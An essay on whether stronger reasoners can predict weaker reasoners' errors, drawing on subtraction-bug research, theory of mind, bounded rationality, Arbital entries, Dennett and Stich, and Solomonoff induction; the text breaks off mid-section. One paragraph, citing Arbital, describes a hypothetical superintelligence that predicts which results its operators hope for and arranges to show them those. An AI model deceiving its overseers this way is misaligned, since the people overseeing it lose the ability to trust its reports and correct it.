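# Whether a more capable mind can model the reasoning errors of less capable minds

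## What it means to model another mind's error

To model another mind's error is to work out where, how or why someone else's reasoning goes wrong. Teachers do it with pupils, chess players with opponents, and advertisers with customers. Many people assume that a stronger reasoner can predict and understand a weaker one's mistakes, and that the weaker one can't do the same in return. The evidence for and against this is spread across philosophy, psychology, economics and computer science, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the words "capable", "error" and "model" loosely.

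One mind is "more capable" than another if it does better on a stated range of tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is more capable than a schoolchild at subtraction but not at reading. The range must exclude predicting other people's mistakes, because otherwise a more capable mind would be better at predicting them by definition. The claim worth testing is that being good at subtraction, at chess, or at most things brings a better grasp of how others fail at them.

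An error is a failure to meet some standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses arithmetic to distinguish three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory covers how people actually do arithmetic, a normative theory sets the standard (for whole numbers, the Peano axioms), and a prescriptive theory recommends how a particular learner should proceed. Children and adults need different lessons, but the same axioms determine whether their sums are right. The standard also depends on what the person is trying to do. A child who answers 26 to 52 − 38 has subtracted incorrectly, but 26 would be correct if the exercise had asked for the difference between the two digits in each column. Outside arithmetic, the standard may be logic or the reasoner's own aims. Someone who wants to save money but buys the more expensive of two identical tins has made an error relative to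 his own aim.

### Five abilities and one wrong answer

The child who writes 26 as the answer to 52 − 38 works column by column and always takes the smaller digit from the larger. She takes 2 from 8 in the units column and writes 6, then takes 3 from 5 in the tens column and writes 2. To reach the right answer, 14, she would have to borrow, turning the 5 into a 4 and the 2 into a 12, and then work out 12 − 8 and 4 − 3. This mistake is common. Brown and VanLehn (1980) list it among pupils' faulty procedures in *Repair Theory*, with 81 − 38 = 57 as their example.

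"Modelling" this error could mean any of five things.

1. Predicting how often it occurs: "A third of the class will miss this sum."
2. Predicting which wrong answer she gives: "She will write 26."
3. Recognising the error when shown it: "26 is wrong."
4. Explaining the process behind it: "She takes the smaller digit from the larger because she doesn't know how to borrow."
5. Reproducing it on demand: filling in a fresh page of sums as she would, with 57 for 81 − 38.

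People can have one of these abilities without the others. An education official with last year's test results can accurately estimate how many pupils will get the subtraction wrong without knowing what answers they will give. Anyone who can subtract will recognise that 26 is wrong, but that doesn't help them predict what the next child will write.

Predicting the particular answer is harder, because children really use several procedures that give wrong answers. Some pupils in the catalogue add ten to the units but forget to take one from the tens, which gives 24. Others take one from the tens but still subtract the smaller digit from the larger, which gives 16. Some change the 2 into a 10 instead of a 12 and get 12, and some just add and get 90. A forecaster who knows only that a child "can't borrow" has no way to choose among these. But a correct forecast doesn't require any understanding.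 Someone with the girl's old exercise books could look up what she did with similar sums and correctly predict 26 without knowing that the answer should be 14.

Explaining a pupil's error takes more than predicting the digits she writes. Two other faults from the catalogue can produce the same answer. When borrowing, one pupil adds one to the top tens digit instead of subtracting one, so she works out 6 − 3. Another subtracts the one from the bottom tens digit, and works out 5 − 2. Both write 34. Their answers will match on every two-digit sum where the top tens digit is below nine and the bottom one is above zero. A forecaster who assumed both pupils had the same fault could predict their answers correctly for weeks while badly misunderstanding one of them.

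Researchers disagree about how deep an explanation of an error must go. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, presented their diagnostic program as a way of explaining why a pupil errs, where earlier methods only identified the mistake. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, regarded even a faulty procedure that exactly reproduces a pupil's answers as "only a notation" for the error, because it doesn't explain how the pupil acquired it. For example, saying that a pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger describes her process, and adding that she never learned to borrow begins to explain its cause.

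A person can explain an error without knowing that it is one. A classmate with the same habit can describe the procedure perfectly and reproduce the error repeatedly, because she makes it herself, but she will insist that 26 is right.

Reproducing a child's errors is nearly the same as predicting them when the errors are regular, but the two differ when they are not. Suppose a boy gets seven in ten subtraction problems that require borrowing right, and there is no way to tell which three he will miss. A forecaster who wants the most correct predictions should predict the right answer every time, and will be correct on 70% of the problems. The same sheet of answers fails as an imitation of the boy because it contains no mistakes.

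### Systematic errors and slips

The girl's errors are systematic in Brown and VanLehn's sense, meaning that some procedure would produce her wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn contrast such errors with slips, which are unintended actions, such as writing 7 − 2 = 4 when one knows better.

One answer isn't enough to tell a slip from a faulty procedure. If a slip leaves a random wrong digit in the units column, it will match the smaller-from-larger rule one time in nine, and five slips in a row will all match it about once in 59,000. For the same reason, Brown and VanLehn accept that a faulty procedure exists only if it generates the answers to an entire test.

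Anyone who knows the girl's procedure can predict her answer to a sum she has never seen, but the best forecast for slips is a rate. If a pupil slips on one sum in twenty, a set of a hundred sums will contain about five slips, usually between three and seven, and even a very clever person couldn't tell from the questions where they will fall. If an observer noticed that the slips cluster at the end of the lesson, when the pupil is tired, the forecast would improve. But the improvement would come from new information about the pupil, which someone of ordinary ability could use just as well.

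Systematic errors aren't permanent, either. VanLehn reports that faulty procedures appear and vanish over short periods, sometimes in the middle of a test, and that one often replaces another. His explanation is that a pupil can have a stable gap in her knowledge and improvise around it differently each time. A child who gets stuck at 2 − 8 might swap the digits and write 6 in one sum, then write 0 in the next. An observer who knows about the gap could list both answers in advance and still not know which one the child would give.

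### Two accounts of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and reasoning to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery, so he is probably on his way to the grocery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out that the name seems to imply that people do this by using a theory, which is disputed.

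In the best-known test of this ability, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the ball to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds generally give the right answer, the basket, and three-year-olds generally don't. Passing the test is weak evidence that someone can model an error of reasoning, because Sally reasons soundly from information that is out of date. The girl with the subtraction sum has all the information in front of her and makes a mistake in her reasoning.

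Philosophers and psychologists have two classic accounts of how people model other minds. On the *simulation* account, people predict what someone will do by pretending to have that person's beliefs and desires, letting their own decision-making run, and attributing the result to that person. On the *theory* account, people apply stored generalisations about how minds work, mostly without being aware of them. For example, a person who wants something tends to take an action they believe will get it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to ways of forecasting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate it from the specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, as in the theory account, or build a model and test it, as in the simulation account. People who simulate another mind don't need to build a model because they use their own mind as one.

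To predict the girl's answer to 52 − 38, someone using a theory recalls that children who can't borrow often take the smaller digit from the larger, and works out 26 from that rule. Someone using simulation attempts the sum as the girl would, which means first setting aside their own knowledge of borrowing. They might then arrive at 26 or just get stuck. People often fail to set their own knowledge aside and assume others know what they know, a tendency psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Defenders of simulation cite these failures as evidence for their view, because such failures are to be expected if people use their own minds as the model.

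Daniel Dennett objected that simulating something is really a way of applying a theory about it. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend entirely on what he knows about bridges. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that this is true of bridges because people are nothing like them. If two systems are alike in the relevant respects, one can simulate the other without a theory by running a similar process. The reply seems right, but it also implies that the less two minds resemble each other, the more the predictor must rely on knowledge about the other mind. A large difference in ability may well be a relevant difference.

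Heal also limits simulation to steps of thought that make rational sense. You can simulate the decision of someone who wants sushi and believes that a phone call will bring it, but to predict how a drug will affect someone, you need to know what the drug does. Errors of reasoning don't fit neatly into either case. Taking 2 from 8 is a thought about numbers, not a chemical effect, but the problem doesn't justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, though the evidence doesn't yet establish how much each contributes.

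### Errors that follow from limits

One way to build stored generalisations about error is to observe mistakes, as researchers did for the subtraction catalogue. Another is to derive the errors from the limits under which a mind works.

This second approach goes back to Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. Economists at the time commonly modelled people as knowing all their options, foreseeing every consequence, and calculating which option is best. Simon wanted to replace this with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing power living things actually have. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines the term as rational choice that takes account of a person's limits in knowledge and computation.

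The statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π shows why computation belongs in the definition. The standard theory of rational choice requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. An ideally rational bettor would therefore have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. A quick guess will probably be wrong, but it may be the best choice given the bettor's own aims.

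Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, and later Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, developed this kind of thought into a method. The modeller specifies the problem that a mind faces, the set $H$ of strategies it could run, and what each strategy costs in time and effort. The modeller then solves for the strategy with the best balance of benefit and cost,

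$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]\big),$$

and compares it with what people do.

A made-up case shows how weighing accuracy against effort can produce a predictable error. A woman estimates a quantity by starting from a number that comes to mind and adjusting it upwards. The starting number is 64 too low. Each adjustment halves the remaining gap, but takes effort that she minds as much as being 5 units off. The first three adjustments close 32, 16 and 8 units. A fourth would close only 4, which isn't worth the effort to her, so she stops 8 short. If she minded the effort as much as being 10 units off, she would stop 16 short. Her estimate always errs towards the starting number, and the error grows when thinking takes more effort. Anyone who knew all these figures could predict her answer exactly without having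 watched her make an estimate.

Lieder and Griffiths think such models can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality. If they are right, many human errors are predictable in principle. But they acknowledge that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given observation. Assuming that people make the best use of limited resources narrows the possibilities, but the modeller still needs evidence about which strategies the people concerned can use and how much time and effort those strategies take. A modeller who can choose these freely can fit almost any error after the fact. Some errors also have little to do with saving effort. The girl who writes 26 is missing a piece of knowledge, and more time to think would probably not get her to 14.

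## General arguments for and against the claim

The idea that a better mind understands a worse one, and not the other way round, goes back at least to Plato. Several general arguments for it start from something a weaker mind can't do and infer something a stronger mind can do. The arguments against it are mostly about how anyone predicts anyone else, and whether being clever helps.

### Knowing both sides

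In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks who would make a good judge of wrongdoers. He says a physician benefits from having suffered many diseases, because he treats bodies with his mind, which bodily illness doesn't spoil. A judge works on minds with his own mind, so he can't prepare by committing crimes. Socrates admits that good people are easily deceived when they are young, because they have no pattern of wickedness in themselves to compare others with. The judge should therefore be an old man who has studied injustice in other people. A criminal seems clever among criminals, since he can consult his own motives, but among good people he is suspicious at the wrong moments and fails to recognise an honest character.

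The argument runs as follows.

1. To recognise a kind of character, a person needs a pattern of it, which comes either from himself or from studying others.
2. A good person has the pattern of goodness in himself and can learn the pattern of badness by long study.
3. A bad person has only the pattern of badness and can't learn the other.
4. So good people can come to know both, and bad people can't.

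Plato was writing about character rather than skill at reasoning, but his argument has the same structure as the claim about errors. The asymmetry depends on the third premise, which he barely supports. He remarks that the bad man meets more bad people than good ones, which would explain why the bad man learns slowly about goodness but not why he could never learn. The second premise is more plausible, but it attributes the good man's advantage to education. On Plato's account, a virtuous youth is worse at spotting a swindler than another swindler is. Paul Shorey's notes to his translation quote George Eliot, who thought the higher nature had to learn to understand the lower "by a good deal of hard experience". In arithmetic, too, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger starts out better able to predict a classmate's identical mistake than a teacher who never made it.

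John Stuart Mill held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. Mill was comparing ways of life, but his appeal to experience can be extended to reasoning errors, since an adult who can borrow in subtraction was once a child who couldn't. However, someone who understood borrowing at the first lesson never experienced that difficulty. And people who did once make a mistake may have forgotten why it made sense to them, which is one form of the curse of knowledge.

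### Vinge's Law and its converse

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's rephrasing of the moral, which is that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. An author would have to be that smart to know what such a character would think.

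Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same thought to real agents, using Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If a weaker player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, he could make those moves himself and play as well as Deep Blue. That contradicts the assumption that he is weaker, so he can't predict all its moves.

The argument works only where the game is too complicated for perfect play. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no opponent is stronger. The argument also needs a time limit. As a commenter on the entry points out, someone with Deep Blue's program and enough paper could work through its calculations by hand and predict every move. The weaker player can still predict some things, such as an obvious recapture or the result of the game. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how the better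 an observer thinks a chess program is, the surer he becomes that it will win and the less sure he is of its next move.

Vinge's Law does not imply its converse, that a stronger agent can predict the exact actions of a weaker one. If a strong player could predict a weak player's every move, she could play as badly as he does whenever she liked, which involves no contradiction. But she could also be the stronger player without this ability, because she can win by finding good moves without foreseeing his bad ones.

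One of Arbital's own examples is a counterexample to the converse, because it describes a program that is hard to predict but plays terribly. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer is then exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's. If he gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% probability, nobody, including Deep Blue, can predict RandomBlue's move more than one time in 20. The observer can tell the two programs apart only by what he expects to happen later. A surprising move from Deep Blue makes him think he will do worse than he expected, while one from RandomBlue makes him think he will win sooner.

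Human errors are not usually random, but a more capable mind can still fail to predict them if it lacks the information that determines them. Suppose a man answers every multiple-choice question he can't solve by following the digits of his childhood phone number. His sister can predict these answers because she remembers the number, but a genius who doesn't know it can't.

Predicting the mistake a particular person is about to make is different from inventing a believable one, which is all a novelist has to do when writing a fool. The fact that novelists find it easier to write a fool than a genius therefore doesn't show that a more capable mind can predict a less capable mind's errors.

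### Foreseeing the direction of an error

A more careful argument concerns bias, a tendency to be wrong in one direction. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be off. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But you shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow any reasoning that led you to this conclusion and would already have corrected its estimate. Arbital compares this with the share prices of large companies, which can be badly wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% correction within the next month.

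A commenter on the entry turns this into a proof that humans cannot predict a superintelligence's biases. The commenter assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. If humans could predict one of its biases, it could too, and would already have removed it. The proof is valid, but the second assumption makes skill at predicting errors part of the definition of "superintelligence". Using the same definition to argue that stronger minds can predict errors would be circular.

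Read in reverse, the idea of efficiency suggests that a stronger mind can foresee the direction of a weaker mind's errors. Let $X$ be the true quantity, $W$ the weaker person's estimate, and $I$ everything the stronger person knows. Her best forecast of his error is

$$\mathbb{E}[W - X \mid I] = \mathbb{E}[W \mid I] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid I].$$

To predict a novice's error, an expert must estimate both the correct answer and the answer he will give. Her skill makes the first estimate accurate, but she needs to know something about him to get the second right. Suppose a jar contains 1,000 beans and she estimates 980. Once she sees that he has written 700, she can tell that he is roughly 280 too low. Before she sees his answer, she can't predict from her estimating skill alone whether he will guess high or low. Similarly, an amateur investor can't expect to beat the market, but nobody could work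 out from share prices which shares he will mistakenly buy.

Weaker parties can also foresee the errors of stronger ones. Companies often persist for years in mistakes that many investors recognise, and Arbital notes that a company's share price commonly rises as soon as it abandons one. A large company can do far more than any one of its investors, but it isn't efficient relative to them. One critic in the comments objects that efficiency roughly means being smarter than someone in every way, whereas discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways.

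Writers on superintelligence often assume that such a system would understand human weaknesses. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a system that was efficient relative to all of humanity could anticipate any tactic a human had thought of. With a realistic model of human psychology, it might guess which results its operators hoped to see and arrange to show them those. That would require predicting errors, because the operators would have to draw a false conclusion from what they saw. But the same entry treats modelling people as a distinct capability, and mentions a possible "behaviorist" AI that has less of it. If designers can withhold this ability from an otherwise powerful system, greater capability doesn't automatically bring it. A critic in the comments adds that the entry's author often describes safety problems as hard precisely for systems that aren't yet efficient,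 especially at predicting human behaviour. Such a system might be superhuman at engineering but only mediocre at predicting what people will do.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a more general reason for doubt. Exact simulation becomes exponentially more complex, approximate models accumulate errors, and past some point extra intelligence does little to improve prediction. These limits matter more for some human errors than others. A child's answer to the next sum depends on only a few steps of thought, but a family's bad financial decisions over the next ten years will depend on many events that haven't happened yet.

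### Treating the weaker mind as a mechanism

A stronger mind might not need to think of a weaker one as a reasoner. *Relative Abstracted Agency* (Audere, 2023) places ways of modelling a target on a spectrum, from those that rely most on its goals to those that rely most on its inner workings.

| Way of modelling | What the modeller uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | The target's goals, to predict outcomes but few particular actions | An amateur predicting the result of Magnus Carlsen's next chess game |
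| Projecting | The target's goals and the modeller's own search for the best action | A good player facing a chess program she has a small chance of beating |
| Psychologizing | The same, adjusted for the target's habits and flaws | Kasparov steering Deep Blue into the kind of position he thought it handled badly |
| Mechanizing | The particular processes inside the target | People predicting how a jellyfish will behave |
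| Simulating | A detailed working copy of the target | Omega, the near-perfect predictor of philosophers' thought experiments |

Audere claims that a modeller with an overwhelming predictive advantage over a target will usually do best by mechanizing or simulating it. Such a modeller could predict a pupil the way an engineer predicts a machine, without asking what it would be sensible for her to write, so her mistakes would be no harder to predict than her correct answers.

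But the modeller in this claim already has a predictive advantage. Audere describes which methods suit someone much better at predicting, which leaves open whether being better at chess or subtraction makes anyone better at predicting. Audere also lists information about the target as a separate factor. Any modeller that fits inside the universe probably needs a large share of a complicated target's details to simulate it well. A clever modeller can get more out of each detail, but can't deduce facts such as a stranger's childhood phone number.

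Audere proposes a measure of how far a target is worth treating as an agent. It is the value to the modeller of one more bit of information about the target's goals, divided by the value of one more bit about its physical state. The ratio is below one for a person modelling a rock and above one for a person modelling a superintelligence. A schoolgirl doing subtraction obviously wants to get the sum right, so more information about her goals is worth little. Information about how she works is more useful, and her classmates may have more of it than a mathematician does.

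The Kasparov example is even evidence against the supposed asymmetry. Kasparov thought Deep Blue was strong at calculation and weak at strategy, and chose his moves accordingly, although the machine was good enough to beat him in their 1997 match. Someone can have a useful model of a stronger opponent's weaknesses without being able to predict every move.

### Interpretation that begins with rationality

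Commenters on Audere's post pointed out that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had discussed similar ideas decades earlier. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett distinguished three stances someone might take towards a chess computer. From the physical stance, they predict its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, they attribute beliefs and desires to it and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett thought that people ordinarily take the intentional stance towards each other and towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese.

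Dennett holds that this method depends on assuming that the target is rational. If a mouse might believe there is a cat on the left and draw no conclusion from it, attributing the belief to the mouse gives us no way to predict where it will go. Donald Davidson similarly argued that to interpret what other people say, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true and consistent.

If minds predict other minds by working out what they rationally ought to do, greater ability seems useless for predicting errors. A stronger chess player is better at finding the best move in her opponent's position, but he errs exactly when he doesn't play it. She knows more accurately what he ought to do, so she predicts less accurately when he does something else. Dennett acknowledged that predictions made this way, from what he called the intentional stance, can fail when people have lapses. He later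 said that predicting lapses was in principle beyond the stance's scope. When people do predict a lapse, such as an opponent forgetting about a knight once the queen moves, he said they are using loose generalisations about human frailty.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that this misdescribes how people deal with error, because we describe familiar errors in terms of beliefs and desires all the time. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich first supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

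According to Stich, we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal of rationality. He illustrates this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied that it was dangerous, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We readily accept that Oscar didn't believe something that followed from his other beliefs. Otto has memorised a rule to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He sees the light flash but does nothing, and says it never occurred to him to give the order. We suspect Otto of lying because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

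This argument supports the view that we can predict errors, but it counts against the idea that more capable minds are better at it. If we best understand the errors we could make ourselves, a much more capable mind should find many of ours baffling. A mind that could see the theorem at a glance might regard Oscar as we regard Otto, and look for a motive for sabotage.

A stronger mind could avoid this by learning how the weaker one departs from its own standard. Stich finds the beginnings of this approach in Dennett's writings, although Dennett had doubts about it. The approach describes a reasoner by the set $T$ of steps the reasoner takes from one belief to another. An ideal reasoner's $T$ contains every valid step, and a real person's has fewer. Before the new theorem, Oscar's $T$ wouldn't contain the step from his data to the danger. A stronger mind that knows someone's $T$ should be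 able to follow it easily, and may do so faster and more reliably than the person does. But it has to learn what is in $T$ by observing similar people, as researchers did when they compiled their catalogue of subtraction errors.

### When simulation misses the mistake

The alternative to starting from an ideal is to use one's own mind as a model of the other person's. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, accept that people sometimes do this. If Stich wants to predict what Nichols will get for 123 + 456 + 789, he can do the sum himself and predict that Nichols will also get 1,368. He can rely on this because he thinks they are about equally good at arithmetic. If Nichols always forgot to carry, he would get 1,258, and Stich, who carries correctly, would wrongly predict 1,368.

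The philosophers Stich and Nichols are sceptical that people routinely predict others by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making. If people did, a predictor with a mind similar to the target's should foresee the target's error by making the same error in imagination. Stich and Nichols argued that people often fail to foresee errors of a kind they would make themselves. Their best-known example came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted more money to sell it than people who had been handed one. Stich and Nichols found that people who only heard about the situation didn't predict this difference, and concluded that they were applying a theory of behaviour that lacked the relevant fact. Other researchers then had difficulty reproducing the lottery effect, which weakens this example.

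Alvin Goldman replied that the predictors may have simulated the wrong situation, since reading about a lottery ticket isn't much like holding one you picked yourself. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a predictor needs accurate inputs as well as a similar mind. Jane Heal replied that such cases fall outside the limit she sets on simulation, because they involve irrational influences on a decision. Her reply protects her theory by conceding that a predictor will need something other than simulation for some errors.

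On Stich and Nichols's view, people who are just as prone to an error as others can still fail to predict it in them. Goldman's view implies that predictors do better the more their minds resemble the target's. Greater ability doesn't explain accurate prediction on either view.

### Many ways to be wrong

Many problems have one right answer and many wrong ones. To predict a good mathematician's answer to 5 × (2 + 8), a forecaster only has to solve the problem correctly. The mathematician could add first and multiply 10 by 5, or multiply first and add 10 and 40, and would get 50 either way. A pupil who doesn't understand brackets might get 18 by ignoring them, or 15 by adding all three numbers, so predicting his answer requires knowing how he misunderstands the problem.

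A pupil's reasoning errors can depend on his history in ways the problem doesn't reveal. Suppose a boy sees one worked example, in which a 30-kilometre walk at 6 kilometres an hour takes 5 hours, and concludes that you divide the first number by the second. Asked how far someone gets at 6 kilometres an hour in 2 hours, he answers 3 instead of 12. Only someone who knew about the earlier example and what he concluded from it could have predicted his answer.

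How much this matters depends on whether the wrong answers are spread out. If $p$ is the chance that someone answers correctly, and $c$ is the share of wrong answers that are the most common one, the best single prediction succeeds with probability

$$\max\big(p,\ (1-p)\,c\big).$$

Poor performers are hard to predict when their errors vary, but much easier when most of their errors are the same. Always predicting the right answer succeeds 95% of the time for someone who is right 95% of the time. For someone who is right 20% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over eight wrong answers, this is still the best strategy, but it succeeds only 20% of the time. If 80% of that person's errors are the same wrong answer, predicting that answer succeeds 64% of the time.

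This comparison is between the minds being predicted, but the original claim also concerns the mind doing the predicting. Suppose Ann answers all of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and Ben answers 40 correctly. Each predicts the other's answers by assuming the other chose the same ones. Each is right 40 times, because their answers match only on the questions Ben answered correctly. Ann's greater knowledge gives her no advantage in this task until she learns something about Ben's mistakes.

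Ann and Ben differ in how they could get better at predicting each other's answers. Ben could improve only by finding the correct answers to questions he now gets wrong, which would also bring his ability closer to Ann's. Ann could improve by learning that Ben picks the longest option whenever he is unsure, and this would not make her any worse at the test. A third student with Ben's habits might predict him perfectly from the start.

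### What would distinguish the arguments

These arguments imply different results when people or machines try to predict weaker reasoners. If ability itself helps, the more capable predictors should do better among those who know equally little about the target. If Plato was right about education, experience of other people's mistakes should matter more than ability, and a very capable predictor without it should do badly.

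Predictors who use their own minds as models should do best with people slightly less capable than themselves and get worse as the gap in ability widens. Predictors who instead treat the person they are predicting as a mechanism should not have this difficulty if they have enough information about that person.

Any advantage should also depend on the type of error and on what the predictor is asked to predict. A more capable predictor should have a larger advantage when many people are drawn to the same wrong answer than when wrong answers vary widely, especially since people who solve a puzzle often notice the tempting answer themselves. A predictor might also correctly name the most common mistake but badly underestimate how many people will make it, as the curse of knowledge would suggest.

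In most real comparisons, ability and information are hard to separate, because capable people have often had more chances to observe others. A thought experiment can separate them by assuming a predictor with unlimited computing power, so that only missing information can limit its predictions.

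## An unlimited predictor facing a limited agent

The best-known theory of a predictor with unlimited time, memory and computing power is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed around 1960. It belongs at the "simulating" end of Audere's spectrum because it runs programs that might reproduce the target's behaviour, such as the answers of the girl who can't borrow.

### How Solomonoff induction works

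The method predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A pupil's written answers can take this form, since computers store all text as 0s and 1s.

1. It considers every possible computer program and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs count for more.
2. After each new digit, it discards every program whose output doesn't match the sequence so far.
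3. It predicts the next digit by a weighted vote among the programs that are left.

Suppose three programs are left, with lengths of 10, 11 and 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. If the 10-bit program prints a 1 next and the other two print a 0, the predictor gives 1 a probability of 4/7, or about 57%.

Now let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence, and let $M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the predictor gave to the digit that actually came at step $t$. The error at that step is one minus this probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on the total error, however long the sequence goes on:

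$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big) \le K \ln 2 \approx 0.69K$$

The proof begins with the $K$-bit program, which the predictor never discards, so the total remaining weight never falls below $2^{-K}$. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the digits that occurred equals the fraction of the starting weight that remains, so it is also at least $2^{-K}$. The sum of $-\ln M$ over those digits is therefore at most $K \ln 2$. Since $1 - a$ is never larger than $-\ln a$, the sum of $1 - M$ is also at most $K \ln 2$.

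Suppose the girl's subtraction procedure fits into a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, and that the worksheet is fixed. The predictor's total error is then at most 693, which averages less than 0.07% per digit over a million digits. If the predictor always names the likelier digit, it will be wrong at most 1,000 times, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight.

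This bound does not depend on whether the girl's answers are right. Taking the smaller digit from the larger requires no borrowing, so a program for her faulty procedure is probably shorter than one for correct subtraction. If so, the bound is slightly tighter for her than for a classmate who subtracts correctly.

Arbitrary errors take more bits to describe. For the man who guesses by following the digits of his childhood phone number, the description needs about 33 extra bits to specify the ten-digit number, which adds at most 23 to the total error. After watching him long enough, the predictor could forecast his guesses as well as his sister can. But if he chose 1,000 answers from four options with no rule at all, listing them would take about 2,000 bits, and the bound would be too weak to guarantee better forecasts than guessing.

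The predictor can forecast the girl's wrong answers without recognising that they are wrong, as could someone working from her old exercise books. It can also keep programs for both of the borrowing faults that lead to 34, and forecast 34 whichever fault she has.

### What the guarantee requires

The bound holds only if the predictor considers the target's program. Solomonoff induction considers every program, but most predictors consider far fewer possibilities. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), the AI researcher explains that Bayesian methods generally offer guarantees only for environments that match something in the prior, the range of possibilities they give some weight at the start. Until a teacher thinks of the possibility that a pupil adds one to the tens when borrowing, marking more tests won't make her more confident of it.

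Any physical predictor is also limited in size. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that such an agent must be smaller than its environment. The agent can't contain a full model of everything, though it might have room for a full model of one simpler mind.

The predictor also has to observe the target. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors stop. All 1,000 mistakes could come in the first 1,000 binary digits, which would cover roughly 150 two-digit answers. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about predictions for a pupil's first few pages of sums.

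Knowledge of other pupils can help far more than computing power at this stage. Suppose a teacher knows of 100 equally common faults and is sure that the girl has exactly one of them. The same proof then limits the teacher's total error to $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the teacher can make at most six outright mistakes. All this takes is a catalogue of faults and time to cross out the ones that don't fit. The unlimited predictor could do the same if someone gave it the catalogue or a large pile of other pupils' exercise books, but without either, its guarantee is about 150 times weaker than the teacher's.

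Solomonoff's bound also assumes that the whole sequence follows a rule. In a real classroom, the teacher may choose the questions haphazardly, so that only the answers follow one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, describe Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's earlier proof that the error on digits fixed by a computable pattern still shrinks to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns it shrinks too slowly for the total error to be finite, just as the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit. The sum of the squared errors, however, stays finite. A predictor that takes the questions as given and forecasts only the answers can avoid the problem, because the short proof above then applies to the answers alone.

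Random slips limit the predictor in a different way. For a target that behaves randomly, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a similar bound on the squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, so the predictor learns how often slips occur but not where they will fall. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter compared Solomonoff's method with "informed" predictors, which know the true probabilities from the start, and found that a version of Solomonoff's method does as well as any other, apart from a correction that grows only with the square root of the number of errors. If a pupil slips at random on one sum in twenty, even an informed predictor will be wrong about 50 times in 1,000, however much computing power it has.

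### Predictors that can actually run

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs stop printing but keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever print another digit. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asked how much of Solomonoff induction's generality a computable predictor could keep. He allowed the predictor unlimited time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

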